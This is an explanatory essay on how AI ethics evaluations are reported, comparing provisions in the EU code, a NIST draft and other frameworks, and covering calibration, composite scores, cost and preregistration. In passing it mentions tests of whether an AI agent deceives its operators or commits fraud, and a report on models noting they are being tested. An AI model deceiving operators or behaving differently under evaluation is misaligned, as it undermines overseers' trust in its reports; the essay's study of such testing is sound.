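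Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", is the closest thing to a binding rule. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the International Network, the code requires model evaluations to have internal validity (sound methods), external validity (results that carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. The code might cover a test of whether an AI agent deceives its operators, but probably not an evaluation of how a model advises on family quarrels.

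The table shows which provision comes closest to each measure. A dash means that none of the provisions discussed here comes close.

| Measure | Dhar and colleagues | Reuel and colleagues | NIST AI 800-2 draft | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | – | No separate signal | Statistical analysis of uncertainty | Internal validity, in general terms |
| Consistency under perturbation | The prompting method | A warning when scores differ between set-ups | Sensitivity analyses | Reproducibility, in general terms |
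| Human judgement distribution | – | No separate signal | – | – |
| Calibration | – | No separate signal | – | – |
| Disaggregated results | Scores by benchmark, and a list of languages | Scores by benchmark and subcategory | Results for individual items, as something to consider | – |
| Out-of-distribution split | – | "Splits and holdouts", as a topic to document | External validity, as a design principle | External validity, in general terms |

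Developers can meet most of these provisions without reporting the measure itself. For example, a developer can state the prompting method without trying a second one, and can list 63 languages without giving a score for any of them. The gaps are largest for human judgements and calibration. Standards written for maths or programming tests have little need to cover how people's answers divide, but standards for ethics evaluations do need to.

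The two guides also focus on capabilities, meaning what a model can do. The International Network's document explicitly excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Ethics evaluations include both kinds. An evaluator who followed the Network's document would have guidance on testing whether a model can recognise fraud, but not on testing whether it commits fraud when it manages a company's accounts.

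### The case for asking for more

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to give reliability the same weight as capability. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, giving a model each task five times. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and asked models how confident they were. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. The tests did not concern ethics, but they are evidence that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee progress on other measures.

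They recommend reporting the variation between runs, the effect of rewording, the severity of failures, and how well models' confidence matches their success. The NIST draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and it doesn't mention asking models for their confidence.

Researchers at Princeton University also warn that faulty answer keys distort calibration more than accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent looked better calibrated once they removed tasks with known grading errors. The same would happen in an ethics evaluation. Suppose a model is 95% confident in every verdict and right 95% of the time, so its expected calibration error is zero. If there are two possible verdicts and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy falls to 90.5%, and it seems overconfident by 4.5 points solely because of the label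 errors. Anyone who publishes calibration results for moral cases should therefore say how they checked the labels.

### An audit of 102,000 results

Reuel and colleagues used their database to audit public reporting. It held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and they report three main findings:

- Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test.
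- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that their scheme asks for.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

The basic settings are the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, plus two more for tests of agents. In an ethics evaluation, temperature affects how often a verdict changes between runs, and a tight length limit can cut off a model's reasoning before it reaches a verdict. On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

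The median documentation score of 10.7%, equivalent to three of the scheme's 28 fields, may reflect the database's coverage more than how well the benchmark's makers documented their work. Many of the fields come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark is not among them. In the audit's worked example, the benchmarks on which evaluators had tested GPT-5 scored 93% if they had such a description and 11% if they did not.

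Most scores had been reported by only one party and checked by nobody else, though that party was not necessarily the developer. Outsiders had reported 87% of the GPT-5 results, and only 0.8% of safety benchmark results came from developers alone. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Three organisations gave GPT-5 scores between 84.7% and 98.9% on one maths test.

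Some of these disagreements may not be real. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, which matters on small tests. If a tenth of the verdicts on a 50-case test change between runs, two runs of the same model will differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. The database may also mix up models or benchmarks with similar names. In a check, its software identified models correctly 98.3% of the time, but benchmarks only 77.4%. The audit reports scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on one benchmark, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

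These totals combine all subjects, so they can't show whether ethics evaluations do better or worse than others. They also reflect how fully a score is documented more than how well the evidence supports it. An evaluator could publish the temperature, the length limit and all 28 fields for the invented model Q, and readers still wouldn't learn that it judges by harsh verbs. Reuel and colleagues similarly warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous test.

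### What did the test measure?

Even a well-documented score can mislead if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its name suggests. NIST observes that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid.

*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review, examined 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review covers papers in which developers introduced their benchmarks, while the Evaluation Cards audit covers how others use benchmarks.

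The International Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, explain why the tasks and metrics suit that definition, and measure each component separately. For ETHICS, an exact definition might be "agreement with labels on which at least four of five crowd workers agreed". Using that definition instead of "moral reasoning" would have avoided much of the dispute over the benchmark.

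### How developers fill in the forms

Dhar and colleagues tested their format on existing models, using what the developers had already published. The card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model from 2024, contains one safety result, a score of 80.6. The metric for that score is listed as "N.A.", as are the outside risk assessments. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from 2025, has no safety results and no metric for six of its 11 capability tests.

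Neither card includes a result labelled as ethics or values. Of the six measures, the cards include only a simple form of disaggregation, with separate scores for each benchmark. These omissions are partly due to the format. The cards have no column for a confidence interval, so a developer who had calculated one would have to put it in a footnote. Readers can't calculate the interval themselves, because the card doesn't give the number of test prompts. If OLMo's safety score of 80.6 is the percentage of prompts it passed, the interval would be about ±8 points with 100 independent prompts and about ±2.5 with 1,000.

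We can infer little from two small open models about the long documents that companies publish with their leading models. Some of those documents contain further checks. The Beam report, for example, compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary use. But the two small models do show that a developer can fill in every box of a reporting form and still give readers no way to judge a safety score.

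### Several dimensions in one score

Some ethics benchmarks report several dimensions. In *LLM Ethics Benchmark*, Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) adapted a moral foundations questionnaire, a values survey and a set of moral dilemmas. They scored five models, all now old, on four dimensions and then gave each model a composite score.

| | Composite | Reasoning | Value consistency | Dilemmas | Agreement with people on moral foundations |
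|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 92.3 | 87.6 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.1 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 88.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 75.8 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 76.4 | 78.3 |

The composite matches a plain average of the four scores, and DeepSeek and Gemini tie on it. DeepSeek is 4.4 points ahead on reasoning and 3.2 behind on consistency. It would lead by 0.9 points if reasoning counted for 40% and the other dimensions for 20% each, while Gemini would lead by 0.6 if consistency counted for 40% instead.

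The results table has no confidence intervals. If each score had a standard error of 2 points and the errors were independent, a composite would have a standard error of 1 point. The confidence interval for the difference between two composites would then be about ±2.8 points, three times Claude's lead over GPT-4o.

The dimensions also measure less than their names suggest. The score for agreement on moral foundations uses ratings from 0 to 5 and compares each rating with a single human figure:

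agreement = 1 − average of (|model's rating − human rating| / 5)

If half the people choose 0 and half choose 5, the mean human rating is 2.5. A model that always answers 2.5 gets a perfect score against that mean, although nobody gave that answer. Jiao and colleagues collected standard deviations for the human ratings, but this formula doesn't use them.

Value consistency has a similar formula, which subtracts the average difference between a model's answers to related questions, so a model that gave every question the same rating would score 100%. Jiao and colleagues came closer to measuring consistency under perturbation when they varied the prompts over several rounds. They found Claude the most stable and LLaMA the least. They also give separate scores for five moral foundations. All five models did better on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and sanctity, which the composite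 score does not show.

*ProMoral-Bench* combines accuracy and safety in a single figure, though it also measures stability and refusals. Such figures make models easy to rank, and a company choosing a model needs some way to weigh strengths against weaknesses. But in an average, a high score on one dimension can offset a serious failure on another, unless the evaluator also sets a minimum score for each dimension before seeing the results.

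### Cost in runs and annotators

The usual objection to fuller reporting is that it takes too many resources. Dhar and colleagues say that a standard should not require developers to run tests that need undue computing power. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft intended as the basis for an international standard, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) note that documentation takes time and money and can delay a release, though it can also save work later.

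The cost depends on the measure. An evaluator can calculate confidence intervals and disaggregated results from the original run. Perturbations multiply the number of runs. Testing 400 short cases in four versions, five times each, takes 8,000 answers instead of 400, but at an assumed price of one cent per answer, that costs only $80.

Human judgements cost more. Having 100 people judge each of the 400 cases at 20 cents a judgement would cost $8,000. The evaluator pays this only once, because the same judgements can be used for every model, and could cut it to $2,000 by collecting them for a random quarter of the cases. For agents, the runs cost more than the human judgements. At $5 a run, the same 8,000 runs would cost $40,000, so an evaluator might repeat and vary only 50 of the tasks, for $5,000, and accept wider intervals.

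Automating grading to save money can also change what a test measures. The International Network warns that automation favours whatever a machine can score easily, even if this is only a stand-in for what the evaluator wants to know. In ethics, that favours multiple-choice verdicts over free-text advice. The Network recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

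A standard could therefore require the measures that take little work from everyone and the more demanding ones only for strong claims. A developer who reports 80% agreement with crowd workers needs to add little more than an interval and a breakdown, while one who claims that a model reasons well about ethics should also run the perturbations and contrast pairs.

### Choosing the flattering measure

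More measures also give developers more chances to pick a good result. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good one on six independent measures. Its model will come out ahead on at least one measure 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). A press release that mentions only that measure would be accurate but misleading.

Preregistration makes selective reporting harder. Before running the test, the evaluator publishes the cases or a description of them, the measures, the planned comparisons and the rule for excluding answers. Readers can then see which results are missing. The practice is almost absent from AI evaluation, at least in the audit by Reuel and colleagues. Their database has a field for a link to a preregistration, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

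Preregistration doesn't prove that nobody ran the test earlier in private. It can also be too rigid, since evaluators often need trial runs to find out whether a model can follow the instructions. The International Network recommends recording each change to the method, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An evaluator could experiment freely on 50 practice cases, then register the final method and apply it once to the remaining cases.

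Releasing the results for every case lets readers calculate some of the omitted measures themselves. How many depends on what the release contains:

| What the evaluator releases for each case | What readers can calculate |
|---|---|
| Verdict and label | Accuracy with an interval |
| Features of the case, such as topic, writer and scenario | Breakdowns, and intervals that allow for clusters |
| Verdicts from repeated runs and reworded versions | Noise floor and flip rate |
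| The model's confidence | Calibration |
| The number of people who chose each verdict | Distance from the human judgement distribution |

If an evaluator publishes the cases themselves, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. The evaluator can instead publish the answers and features but keep the stories private. Readers can still recalculate the scores, but they can't check whether a label is right or notice if the stories about wrongdoers all use harsh verbs. One compromise is to publish a random tenth of the stories immediately and the rest when the test is no longer in use.

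### Training to the new measures

Once a standard includes a measure, developers have a reason to train for it. A company could teach its model to give the same verdict on the published paraphrases, or to report lower confidence on topics that usually divide people. The scores would improve even if the model still relied on shortcuts.

Training for a measure can be legitimate. A model that learns to ignore irrelevant wording in general has improved, and its flip rate should fall. The measure becomes misleading when the model learns only the test's particular changes. An evaluator can check for this with new, private perturbations of the same kinds. If a model changes 2% of its verdicts on the published rewordings and 12% on the private ones, with the same cases and noise floor, it has probably learned to handle the published rewordings specifically.

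It is harder to score well with a simple trick when the measures reward opposite behaviors. A model that labels every case morally wrong can't do well on accuracy, flip rate and contrast pairs together, though a developer could still train on examples of all three.

A standard can also focus attention on the wrong things. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme reflects a literature dominated by English-language tests and the largest models, and they let outsiders propose changes to it. An ethics standard written now would probably have the same bias, with paraphrases in English and human judgements from American crowd workers. If it also specified which perturbations to use, developers would know exactly what to train on. It might be better for the standard to require a flip rate and a noise floor but let each evaluator choose new perturbations and explain the choice.
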